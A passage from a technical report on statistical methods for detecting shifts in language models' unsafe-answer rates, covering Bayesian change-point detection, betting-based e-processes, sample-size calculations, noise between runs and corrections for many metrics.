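The prior should describe the rates that the developer's models could plausibly have, and a tester should show results for more than one hazard rate. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019) similarly argues that Bayesian online change-point detection, which assumes a fixed hazard function and fixed model parameters, gives poor results when these are badly chosen.

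The noise model can also fail, because the beta-binomial calculation assumes that all versions within a run share exactly one unsafe rate. If their true rates vary around 2% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the chance of 20 unsafe answers without any lasting change is 0.67%, compared with 0.17% at a fixed rate of 2%. The same count is then much weaker evidence of a change. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) describes this lack of robustness to outliers and wrong models as a significant flaw inherited from Bayesian inference, and proposes a version of the method that gives suspicious observations less influence.

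### Segmenting a finished series

Offline segmentation methods search a finished series for the set of change points that minimises the total misfit of all segments plus a penalty β for each change. Without the penalty, every point would become its own segment. Binary segmentation finds the best single split, then repeats the search inside each half, which is fast but can miss the best overall arrangement. PELT, from *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), finds the exact minimum and discards candidate positions that can no longer be optimal. Its expected running time is linear in the length of the series if change points keep appearing as the series grows. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) lists uses on DNA sequences and oceanographic data. In the six-version series, splitting off the last version improves the log-likelihood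 by 3.2, so a penalty of 3 yields one change and a penalty of 4 yields none. The choice of β therefore affects the result about as much as the hazard rate does in Bayesian detection.

### Betting that something has changed

The betting approach starts with a bet that is fair if the baseline holds. With a baseline unsafe rate of 2%, for example, a ticket that pays 50 if the next answer is unsafe and nothing if it is safe is worth 1. A tester who suspects that the rate has risen starts with a wealth of 1 and buys such tickets at that price before each answer. No way of buying them makes money on average if the baseline still holds, but buying them does if the rate has risen.

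Let the tester stake 1/49 of the current wealth each time. A safe answer leaves 48/49 of the wealth, or 0.980 of it. An unsafe answer leaves 48/49 + 50/49 = 2, so the wealth doubles. Four answers might go as follows:

| Answer | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 1.959 |
| Safe | 0.980 | 1.919 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 3.838 |

At a rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 1, as it should be in a fair game.

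The multipliers are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 2% to 4%, so the logarithm of the wealth is the CUSUM sum without its resets. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that when the baseline and the alternative are both known, betting with the likelihood ratio makes wealth grow fastest on a logarithmic scale. If the true rate is 4%, the wealth grows by about 0.8% per answer and reaches 20 after roughly 400 answers.

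An e-process is the running wealth in such a game. More exactly, it is a number that never goes below zero and whose average, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever the tester chooses to stop. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build one for language models by giving the same prompts to the original and current models and betting on the difference in their scores. The tester needs no numerical baseline, but the original model must still be available to query.

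The result that makes e-processes useful is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the tester stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and let f be the share of unchanged models for which this ever happens. Those cases contribute at least 20 × f to the average wealth at stopping, and the rest contribute at least zero. The average can't exceed 1, so f is at most 1/20, or 5%.

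The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning it holds however often the tester inspects the data, even if the number of prompts isn't fixed in advance. The tester may stop early, continue for another year, or add prompts because the results look interesting. Repeating an ordinary significance test does not give this guarantee.

### Choosing the stake

A bad bet cannot break the 5% limit, but it can lose money, which delays the detection of a real change. In the extreme case, a tester stakes everything on the next answer being unsafe. One safe answer then takes the wealth to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". A tester who stakes half the wealth each time can also fail. Even after the unsafe rate has doubled to 4%, the logarithm of the wealth falls on average, because there are about 24 safe answers for each unsafe one and every safe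 answer halves the wealth.

Nobody knows the new rate in advance, so testers split the initial wealth among several bets, each tuned to a different rate, and add up the results. This is valid because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process. Testers can't pick only the best bet afterwards, because that choice would use results that were unknown when the bets were placed.

The Beta(2, 98) prior from the Bayesian example can determine how the stake is split across possible new rates. Suppose a version gives 20 unsafe answers out of 500. A tester who knows that the baseline is exactly 2% and bets only on a new rate of 4% multiplies the stake by 53. Splitting the stake across all rates according to the prior multiplies it by 9.0. The Bayesian calculation, which also had to estimate the baseline, gave a ratio of 4.8. The data are the same in all three cases, so the differences come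 entirely from what the tester knew or assumed.

When the baseline is a single known rate, the wealth from a spread bet equals the Bayes factor, the ratio by which a Bayesian multiplies prior odds. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the two have different meanings and that the equality no longer holds when the baseline is a set of possible rates. In a bet, the prior only determines how the money is divided. A wrong prior makes the tester slower to detect a change, whereas it gives a Bayesian a wrong probability.

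Bets also work for scores that aren't just yes or no. For a judge's score x between 0 and 1 and a baseline mean m, the multiplier 1 + λ(m − x) grows when scores fall, and its average is 1 if the mean has stayed at m. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses multipliers of this form to monitor the judge itself, by having it rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't require normally distributed scores, which is an advantage over the charts in the previous section.

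A betting-based test requires every bet to be fair given everything seen so far. If a tester runs the prompts in a fixed order with the difficult ones grouped together, the chance of an unsafe answer within a group is far above 2% even though the model hasn't changed, and the tester wins money that isn't evidence of a change. Drawing the prompts at random avoids this particular problem.

### Restarting the bet

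An e-process that begins on launch day has the same weakness as a CUSUM without resets. If the model stays stable for a long time, the e-process loses most of its wealth before the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet with a stake of 1 at every time step and letting each bet run. The e-detector is either the sum of the wealths from all these bets or the largest of them. When the baseline and the new rate are known, the sum is the Shiryaev-Roberts sum used to prove the CUSUM guarantee.

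The table applies the bet on 4% to the invented series, plus a seventh version that also has 20 unsafe answers. The multiplier for a version is the product of its 500 single bets. For the last column, the tester divides one stake among all future versions, giving version s a share of 1/(s(s + 1)). The first three shares are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and all the shares add up to 1.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Multiplier | One bet since version 1 | New stake of 1 each version | One stake spread over versions |
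|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.0073 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.00015 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.086 | 0.000013 | 0.088 | 0.0045 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.010 | 0.0000001 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| 6 | 20 | 53 | 0.000007 | 53 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 20 | 53 | 0.0004 | 2,870 | 68 |

The single bet never recovers its losses from five ordinary versions. Adding a new stake at each version brings the total to 53 at version 6, just enough to set off an alarm at a threshold of 50. That threshold guarantees an average of at least 50 versions before a false alarm because, as with the Shiryaev-Roberts sum, the average total grows by at most one per version while nothing has changed.

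Dividing a single stake gives the stronger guarantee. The total staked never exceeds 1, so by Ville's inequality a threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. But only 1/42 of the stake was reserved for version 6, so the detector doesn't raise an alarm until version 7.

With divided stakes, the detection delay grows slowly the later the change comes. If tests run daily, the stake is divided over days as before, and the rate rises from 2% to 4% on day 100, then the stake for that day is 1/10,100 and the bet needs about 1,540 answers after the change to reach 20. If the change comes on day 1,000, it needs about 2,120. A detector with a fresh stake for every answer and a threshold of 10,000 needs at most about 1,160 answers, whenever the change occurs. Shin and colleagues note that with divided stakes the delay typically increases with the logarithm of the change time.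 Saha and Ramdas prove a delay bound with an extra term of that order in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

Restarting does not correct a wrong baseline, which causes false alarms here just as it does with CUSUM. Shin and colleagues allow some slack in the baseline by letting the rate vary between observations, provided it stays at or below a stated ceiling until the change. In their example, a basketball team's chance of winning varies from game to game but never exceeds 49% before the change.

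Saha and Ramdas's method does not use a ceiling on the rate. It runs a separate set of restarted bets against every constant rate the model could have had, and signals only when the least successful set has made enough money, so that no single constant rate fits the whole series. This is attractive for safety metrics with short histories, but the method needs a lot of data. In the six-version series, a constant rate of 2.33% fits all the data reasonably well, and even a bet placed with hindsight on the last version would multiply its stake by only about 12 against that rate. The method may never detect a change in the first few observations, because a series that changes immediately looks the same as one that was always at the new rate.

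### Comparing the guarantees

The methods share a good deal of arithmetic, but they limit different things.

| Detector | Limit on false alarms | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | At least b observations on average before a false alarm | A known baseline distribution and independent observations |
| E-detector, new stake each time | The same, and a chance of at most t/b of a false alarm within the first t observations | Bets that are fair or unfavourable while nothing has changed |
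| E-process, or restarted bets with a divided stake | A chance of at most α of ever raising a false alarm | The same |
| Bayesian, alarm when the probability of change passes 1 − α | A chance of at most α that the alarm comes before the change | A correct prior and a correct noise model |

A CUSUM chart on an unchanged model will give a false alarm sooner or later. With an ARL of 10,000 answers, a team that runs 100,000 should expect around ten false alarms. An e-process with a threshold of 20 has at least a 95% chance of never giving one.

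Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, examines how unevenly false alarms can fall over time for a given ARL. A rule that tosses a coin on the first answer, raises an alarm on heads, and otherwise stays silent for 20,000 answers has an ARL of about 10,000, but half of all users get a false alarm immediately. An e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 can't behave this way, because its chance of a false alarm within the first 500 answers is at most 5%. Ramdas also proves, conversely, that every alarm rule satisfying a slightly stronger form of this limit, in which the monitoring period may depend on the data, is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

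Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian rule raises an alarm when the probability that a change has already happened passes a threshold. Xie and colleagues describe it as optimal for minimizing the average delay under a limit on false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets the threshold at 1 − α, which keeps the probability of a premature alarm to at most α. In the invented series, the probability of any change by version 7 is 44% with a hazard of 1 in 50 and 94% with a hazard of 1 in 5, so a tester with a 95% threshold would not yet have raised an alarm in either case.

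All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose a tester uses a hazard of 1 in 5 when the true figure is 1 in 50, and the results from one new version raise the probability of a change to 95%. With the correct hazard, the same data would give about 61%. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) observes that earlier studies seldom analysed the false-alarm rate or delay of the Adams and MacKay method. It uses a restarted variant for yes-or-no data, with proven limits on both.

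The right limit on false alarms depends on the consequences of a false alarm. An outside auditor who would publicly accuse a provider of swapping its model needs a small chance of *ever* being wrong, and can wait a few hundred answers longer. An internal team that checks an alarm by re-running some prompts can tolerate a false one every few months, so a CUSUM or an e-detector with fresh stakes suits it better. For half a dozen released versions, I expect the Bayesian calculation to be the most useful of the three, because it at least shows how much of the answer comes from the prior.

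The methods can also be combined. An e-process raises an alarm but doesn't estimate when the change happened, and the alarm date is a poor estimate because it always comes after the change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses an e-process to decide whether to raise an alarm and a Bayesian calculation to estimate the date of the change. A mistaken prior would then make the estimated date less accurate without affecting the false-alarm limit.

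## How much data a real shift requires

A detector can find a shift only if there are enough answers to distinguish it from noise, so a tester should calculate how many are needed before choosing a method. The simplest case compares two versions when the date of the change is known and the answers are independent. The sample sizes below are calculations for this report unless a source is cited.

### Two versions, independent answers

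Suppose each version gives n answers and the true unsafe rates are p₁ and p₂. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate signals when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured difference also varies around the true one, and one time in five it lands more than 0.84 standard errors too low. To signal four times out of five (80% power), the test therefore needs a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 SE and solving for n gives

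n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a rise from 2% to 4%, the bracketed term is 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 1,140 answers per version. The table gives n for other cases.

| Old unsafe rate | Rise of 1 point | Rise of 2 points | Rise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,320 | 770 | 210 |
| 2% | 3,820 | 1,140 | 270 |
| 5% | 8,160 | 2,210 | 430 |
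| 10% | 14,700 | 3,840 | 680 |
| 30% | 33,300 | 8,390 | 1,370 |
| 50% | 39,200 | 9,800 | 1,560 |

Halving a shift multiplies the requirement by three to four. A shift of a given number of points is easier to see from a low baseline, because rates near zero vary less. A *doubling* is harder to see from a low baseline: going from 5% to 10% takes 430 answers per version and going from 1% to 2% takes 2,320. (Rates below one in a thousand need other methods, which come later.)

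Many safety tests are too small to detect shifts of this size reliably. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that public safety datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and it lists studies that used only 40 or 50. With 500 answers per version, a test would detect a rise from 2% to 4% about 46% of the time. For the test to detect a rise 80% of the time, the rate would have to go from 2% to at least about 5.3%.

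A tester can use fewer answers by asking a narrower question. If only a rise matters, a one-sided test needs about 900 answers per version. Comparing the new version with a fixed ceiling of 2%, rather than with measurements of an old version, takes only about 480 answers, because only the new version's rate has sampling error.

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for standard errors on language-model evaluations, and it also covers power analysis and questions that come in groups. Its error bars rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested intervals based on this theorem on small samples. They simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, intervals meant to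 contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

The problem is worse when unsafe answers are rare. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 100 answers will contain no unsafe ones about 13% of the time. The standard interval then has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the rate is zero. Across all samples of this size, the interval contains the true 2% rate only about 87% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 unsafe answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%, which fairly reflects how little the result rules out. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that evaluations that score answers as harmful or non-harmful often leave out statistical uncertainty.

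### Several answers to the same prompt

Testers often sample several answers to each prompt, since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Ten answers to one prompt give a tester less information than one answer to each of ten prompts, because some prompts are riskier than others.

Let pᵢ be the probability of an unsafe answer to prompt i. The between-prompt variance σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ across prompts. The within-prompt variance σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the randomness that remains once the prompt is fixed. The two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt share,

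ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

If ρ is 0, all prompts are equally risky. If ρ is 1, each prompt always gets the same verdict, and a second answer adds nothing. With k prompts and m answers to each, the measured rate has variance

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km) = [p(1 − p)/(km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The last bracket, known in survey sampling as the design effect, is the factor by which the variance exceeds that of km independent answers. The required number of answers grows by the same factor.

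With ten answers per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Detecting the rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 4,200 answers per version instead of 1,140, spread over 420 prompts. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but never below about 340. At a rate of 2%, ρ = 0.3 could mean that one prompt in sixteen gets an unsafe answer 31% of the time and the others never do.

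Published measurements suggest that 0.3 is a fairly low value for ρ, the intraclass correlation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times per question and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning. Neither benchmark measures safety. The best data on refusals come from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and random seed. Larsen does not report ρ, but the published refusal rates and consistency scores imply that, for refusing versus not refusing, it is at least 0.57 for Qwen 2.5, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 and 0.78 for Gemma 3. The lower limit for Qwen 3, which refused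 far more often, is too low to be informative. At ρ = 0.64, ten answers to a prompt carry about as much information as one and a half independent answers.

With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to add prompts than to repeat them. Mustahsan and colleagues show this from the variance formula. The within-prompt term depends only on the total number of runs, which the budget fixes, so a tester can reduce only the between-prompt term, by using more prompts. In their example, the between-prompt variance is five times the within-prompt variance, and 100 prompts with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten prompts with 40 runs each. The paper also gives a simpler standard-error formula that treats every run as independent, but that formula is unsuitable for drawing conclusions about new prompts. With 64 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.66, it makes the error bars about six and a half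 times too narrow.

Prompts can also depend on one another. A safety set often contains many variants of one harmful request, and Beyer and colleagues criticize the widely used AdvBench for being highly repetitive. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such repetition using arithmetic questions generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points with 100 questions from 100 templates and 9.24 points with ten questions from each of ten templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that treated the questions as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Tasks from the same software repository were much less alike than questions from the same template, with a ρ of about 0.04 compared with 0.74.

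Qiu also tested whether the design effect can predict the loss in advance. For the arithmetic questions, the textbook formula underestimated the growth in standard deviation by 13 to 21%. Most of that error came from the comparison case, where drawing 100 templates from a small pool without replacement had made the scores unusually steady. A formula that accounts for the size of the pool predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52. If variants of one harmful request resemble each other as much as Qiu's arithmetic variants did, 500 prompts made from ten versions each of 50 requests give only about as much information as 65 independent prompts.

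Safety datasets rarely label which prompts belong to the same group. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray infer the groups from the similarity of the prompts' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) and use those groups in a Bayesian model. They report that this reduces mean absolute error by 4 to 73% on adversarial-robustness benchmarks.

### Reusing the same prompts

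A tester can win back much of this loss by giving both versions the same prompts and analysing the difference on each. A prompt that is risky for both versions then raises both rates and largely cancels out. The mean difference has variance

σ_d²/k + (σ_w1² + σ_w2²)/(km),

where σ_d² is the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt, and σ_w1² and σ_w2² are the within-prompt variances of the two versions. If the unsafe rate rises by the same amount on every prompt, σ_d² is zero and repeated answers are as good as new prompts.

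Real changes affect prompts less evenly. Suppose the old version gives unsafe answers 31% of the time on one prompt in sixteen. The new version does so 33% of the time on one prompt in eight, including all the prompts that were already risky. The overall rate goes from 2% to 4%, and ρ is 0.3 for both versions.

| Design | Prompts | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each version, one answer each | 1,140 per version | 1,140 |
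| Different prompts for each version, ten answers each | 420 per version | 4,200 |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 910 | 910 |
| Same prompts, ten answers each | 195 | 1,950 |
| Same prompts, ten answers each, conclusion limited to those prompts | 80 | 800 |

With ten answers per prompt, pairing cuts the data requirement by more than half. Dropping σ_d² from the formula, as in the last row, recovers the whole loss and is valid if the tester only wants to know whether the rate changed *on these prompts*. A different set of 80 prompts could easily give a different result, because about five of these 80 would account for the entire old unsafe rate.

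Old prompts can also become less representative over time. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when tested on its training dataset or similar prompts. A developer that fixes failures on its standard set may therefore see the measured unsafe rate fall while the rate on other requests stays the same. Adding some fresh prompts to each comparison and analysing them separately guards against this.

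With one answer per prompt, the usual paired method is McNemar's test, which ignores prompts on which the versions agree. If n₀₁ prompts became unsafe and n₁₀ became safe, the statistic is

χ² = (|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀).

The two models from the start of the report gave 10 and 17 unsafe answers out of 500. If no prompt drew an unsafe answer from both models, the test compares 17 with 10 and the p-value is 0.25. If the successor failed on the same ten prompts and seven more, the test compares 7 with 0 and the p-value is 0.02. The totals are the same either way, so a developer that publishes only totals leaves out information that could determine whether the difference is statistically significant.

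### Small average gains that hide large changes

How much pairing reduces the data needed depends on how evenly the change between versions is spread across questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this spread on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with ten answers per question from each model. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions test knowledge and reasoning, not safety.

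Cacioli classified individual questions using the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to distinguish patients who really improved from those whose scores merely fluctuated. The index divides the change in a question's accuracy by the standard error of that change, and the change counts as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. For Qwen, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably worsened, so the gains and losses largely offset each other, leaving a net gain of 2.8 points. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 both improved overall, but Qwen 3 got worse on law and Llama 3.1 got worse on physics.

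The exact counts may be unreliable. For Llama, the paper reports in one place that 21% of all questions reliably changed, but its counts of improved and worsened questions elsewhere add up to 30%. The method also uses the same standard error for every question, although accuracy varies most on questions of middling difficulty. If a model's true accuracy on a question stayed at 50%, about half the time two sets of ten answers would still differ enough to count as a reliable change.

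Cacioli ran a check that swaps the version labels at random. The number of improvements exceeded the 95% limit from chance for both pairs, but Qwen's 254 deteriorations did not exceed their limit of 299. Because swapping labels reverses a change without removing it, this check mainly tests whether one direction outnumbers the other. The size of the changes is more convincing, because half of Qwen's changed questions moved by at least 0.9, for example from one correct answer in ten to all ten, and sampling noise almost never causes a change that large.

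Testing each question only once misses many of these changes. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with single answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The single answers missed 42% of the changes the index counted, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable according to the index.

Changes this uneven across questions limit what pairing can achieve. Cacioli's Qwen figures imply that the true change per question has a standard deviation of at least 0.38. To establish a two-point average gain that would also hold for new questions, a tester would need about 2,800 questions, however many answers they collected for each. If safety behaves similarly, a new version could start failing on many prompts that the old one handled safely, while an equal number of old failures disappear. The overall unsafe rate would stay flat and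 hide the problem, but a list of changed prompts would show it.

### Noise that more answers do not remove

This section has so far assumed that repeated measurements sample from the same underlying rate. In practice, the rate can change between measurements because someone rewords the prompts, changes the answer format, updates the judge or runs the test on a busier server. These changes affect many answers at once, so drawing more answers in the same run doesn't average out the extra variation, called overdispersion.

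Let τ be the standard deviation of this extra noise for one measurement. A comparison of two versions includes it twice, so the standard error of the difference becomes

SE = √( 2τ² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n ).

As n grows, only the first term remains. If τ is one percentage point, the standard error never falls below √2, or about 1.41 points. A two-point shift is then at most 1.4 standard errors, however many answers are collected. A correct test would detect it at most 29% of the time, compared with 80% in the calculation that gave 1,140 answers.

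A test that ignores τ gives too many false alarms. With 1,140 answers per version and no real change in a rate of 2%, it gives a false alarm about 45% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 answers per version, that rises to about 79%, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real spread barely changes. A very large test set can therefore make an evaluation less trustworthy if the tester uses only the binomial formula.

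The remedy is to repeat the whole measurement under fresh conditions. If each run has *a* answers, detecting the two-point shift takes roughly 1,140 + 3.9*a* answers per version. Eight runs of 285 answers are enough, for a total of 2,280, while runs of 1,140 answers require five, for a total of 5,700. Many small runs therefore need fewer answers than a few large ones, provided that the extra noise differs from run to run. Eight runs on the same afternoon with the same wording may share most of that noise.

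The size of τ depends on what varies. Random seeds alone cause less variation than the headline figures suggest. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Two runs can diverge within the first 1% of their text, and small differences then lead to different tool calls and sometimes to the opposite outcome. Bjarnason et al. calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

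That spread is smaller than independent answers would produce. An agent that solves 34.4% of 500 independent tasks should vary by 2.1 points between runs, but one such agent varied by only 1.5. The runs used the same tasks, so the spread reflects only within-task variance. This is ordinary sampling noise, which more answers reduce, and it doesn't measure how the score would change with other wordings, judges or harnesses.

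In Larsen's results on refusals, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once over the 20 settings, and with Llama 3.1 a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 only 92.5% of the time. That matters a good deal when judging whether a particular request is safe. But the changes go in both directions, so over 876 prompts the overall refusal rate would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

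Changes to the setup can have much larger effects. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack, GCG, against Llama 3.1 8B with several chat templates, token filters and numerical precisions that a researcher might reasonably choose. The five attack success rates ranged from 71% to 85%, with a standard deviation of about five points, though some of that is sampling noise. Removing the system message lowered the rate to 47%.

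An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that varied only the memory and processor limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was six points higher without limits than with strict ones. Part of the gap came from crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and part from strategies that work only with plenty of memory. On SWE-bench, another coding test, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match, and notes that this noise comes on top of the binomial interval. In safety tests, an agent that crashes before completing a harmful task may count as safe.

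Judges also add noise. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 answers, and they put the rate of full compliance at 5.6% and 8.3%. One of them also labeled identical answers inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times on 154 prompts, and the judge's labels for those answers differed on 9 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes some reported gains in attack success to judge errors of this kind. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes computing statistics directly from raw judge scores as standard but risky.

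A setting adds noise to a comparison only if it differs between the two measurements. Using the same judge, harness and hardware for both versions removes most of these effects, except where a setting helps one version more than the other. As with reusing prompts, this makes the comparison more precise, but the result then applies only to that setup.

### Measuring the extra noise

The most direct way to estimate τ is to test an unchanged model repeatedly. Suppose a team runs the same open-weight model once a week for ten weeks, with 1,000 fresh prompts each time. At an unsafe rate of 2%, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of 0.44 points between weeks. If the team observes 1.1 points, the extra noise is

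τ = √(1.1² − 0.44²) ≈ 1.0 point.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.0 points. A hosted model is less suitable for this, since the provider may change it during the ten weeks. If the team reuses the same prompts each week, it should subtract only the within-prompt part of the sampling variance, or it will underestimate τ.

Repeated runs show only the variation caused by factors that change between them. To measure the effect of prompt wording, a team has to write several versions of its prompts and run each version separately. The same applies to answer formats, judges and harness settings. Testing every combination would take many runs, but the team can vary several factors at once and separate their effects with a statistical model.

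A hierarchical model does this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a software package for such models, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe. A simple version for an unsafe-answer rate would be

log( p/(1 − p) ) = α + β × (new version) + u(prompt) + v(wording) + w(run),

where p is the probability of an unsafe answer, α sets the baseline and β is the change between versions. The terms u, v and w each come from a normal distribution with its own variance, which the model estimates from the data. The width of the interval for β then reflects all three kinds of noise.

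Such models also use partial pooling. Each category's estimate lies between its own measured rate and the average of all categories, and is closer to the average when the category has fewer prompts. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that ignoring the grouping biases estimates and can make models appear to differ when they don't. On an agentic benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. The UK AI Security Institute has also published a regression framework of this type for checking judge models.

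If a team measures each version in a single run, β and the two run effects always appear together, and only the prior determines how the model divides the difference between them. The team needs at least two runs per version, and with only two the prior still has considerable influence. A team that has already estimated τ from an unchanged model can use that estimate as the prior. I think this is the best use of those ten weeks of repeated tests.

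### Thirty metrics at once

Safety reports cover many categories, such as weapons, self-harm and privacy. If a team compares two versions on 30 independent metrics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the average number is 1.5. When the metrics overlap, false alarms tend to occur together, so the chance of having any is lower, but the average is the same. Control charts have the same problem. If 30 independent charts each average 370 points between false alarms, together they produce a false alarm about every 13 points.

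The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of metrics, so each test has a limit of 0.05/30, or 0.17%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the metrics are correlated. The cut-off rises from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors, which doubles the number of answers needed to detect a shift from 2% to 4%, to about 2,300 per version for each metric. If the team stays at 1,140 answers, the chance of detecting a real shift of that size in a given metric drops from 80% to 37%.

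The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.10/30, and so on. If ten metrics have really shifted, the cut-off can rise to about 1.7%, and roughly 1,520 answers per version are enough. If only one has shifted, the procedure needs nearly as many answers as Bonferroni. It suits a team that expects a new version to change many metrics and can accept that one alarm in twenty is false.

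Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no such correction because it estimates all the metrics together. Partial pooling pulls extreme results toward the average, which prevents many false alarms but doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. It also shrinks real extremes. If 29 categories stay the same and one gets much worse, the model will underestimate that decline, especially if the category has few prompts.

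Teams that can run more tests can reduce the number of answers they need by confirming each alarm with new data. The team tests all 30 metrics at the 5% level, retests only those that show a significant change, and reports a shift if the second test finds a significant change in the same direction. If nothing has changed, the chance that any metric passes both tests is under 4%. Each test needs about 1,500 answers per version to keep the overall power at 80%, but usually only one or two unchanged metrics will need a second test. The total number of answers is about a third lower than with Bonferroni. Running the second test on another day with reworded prompts also guards against run-to-run noise, which a correction for multiple metrics does not address.

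## Experiments in which the change is known

Counting a detector's hits and false alarms requires knowing which series contain a change and when it happened. In the studies below, the researchers knew this because they made the changes themselves, by retraining a model, editing its weights, replacing a judge or filtering a classifier's input images. The error rates are reliable for those changes. Whether they hold for a developer's next release depends mostly on whether the next change is as large and abrupt as those in the experiments.

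### A betting test on toxicity scores

The study closest to an ordinary safety metric is the one by Richter and colleagues. They asked whether an auditor could tell, from answers alone, that a model had become more toxic than the copy that passed its safety tests. Their betting test goes through the prompts in order:

1. Send the next prompt to the original model and to the current one.
2. Score both answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the scores b (original) and b′ (current).
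3. Feed each score to a small neural network φ, which returns a number between −½ and ½. The network has learned from earlier prompts to return high numbers for scores typical of the original model and low numbers for scores typical of the current one.
4. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
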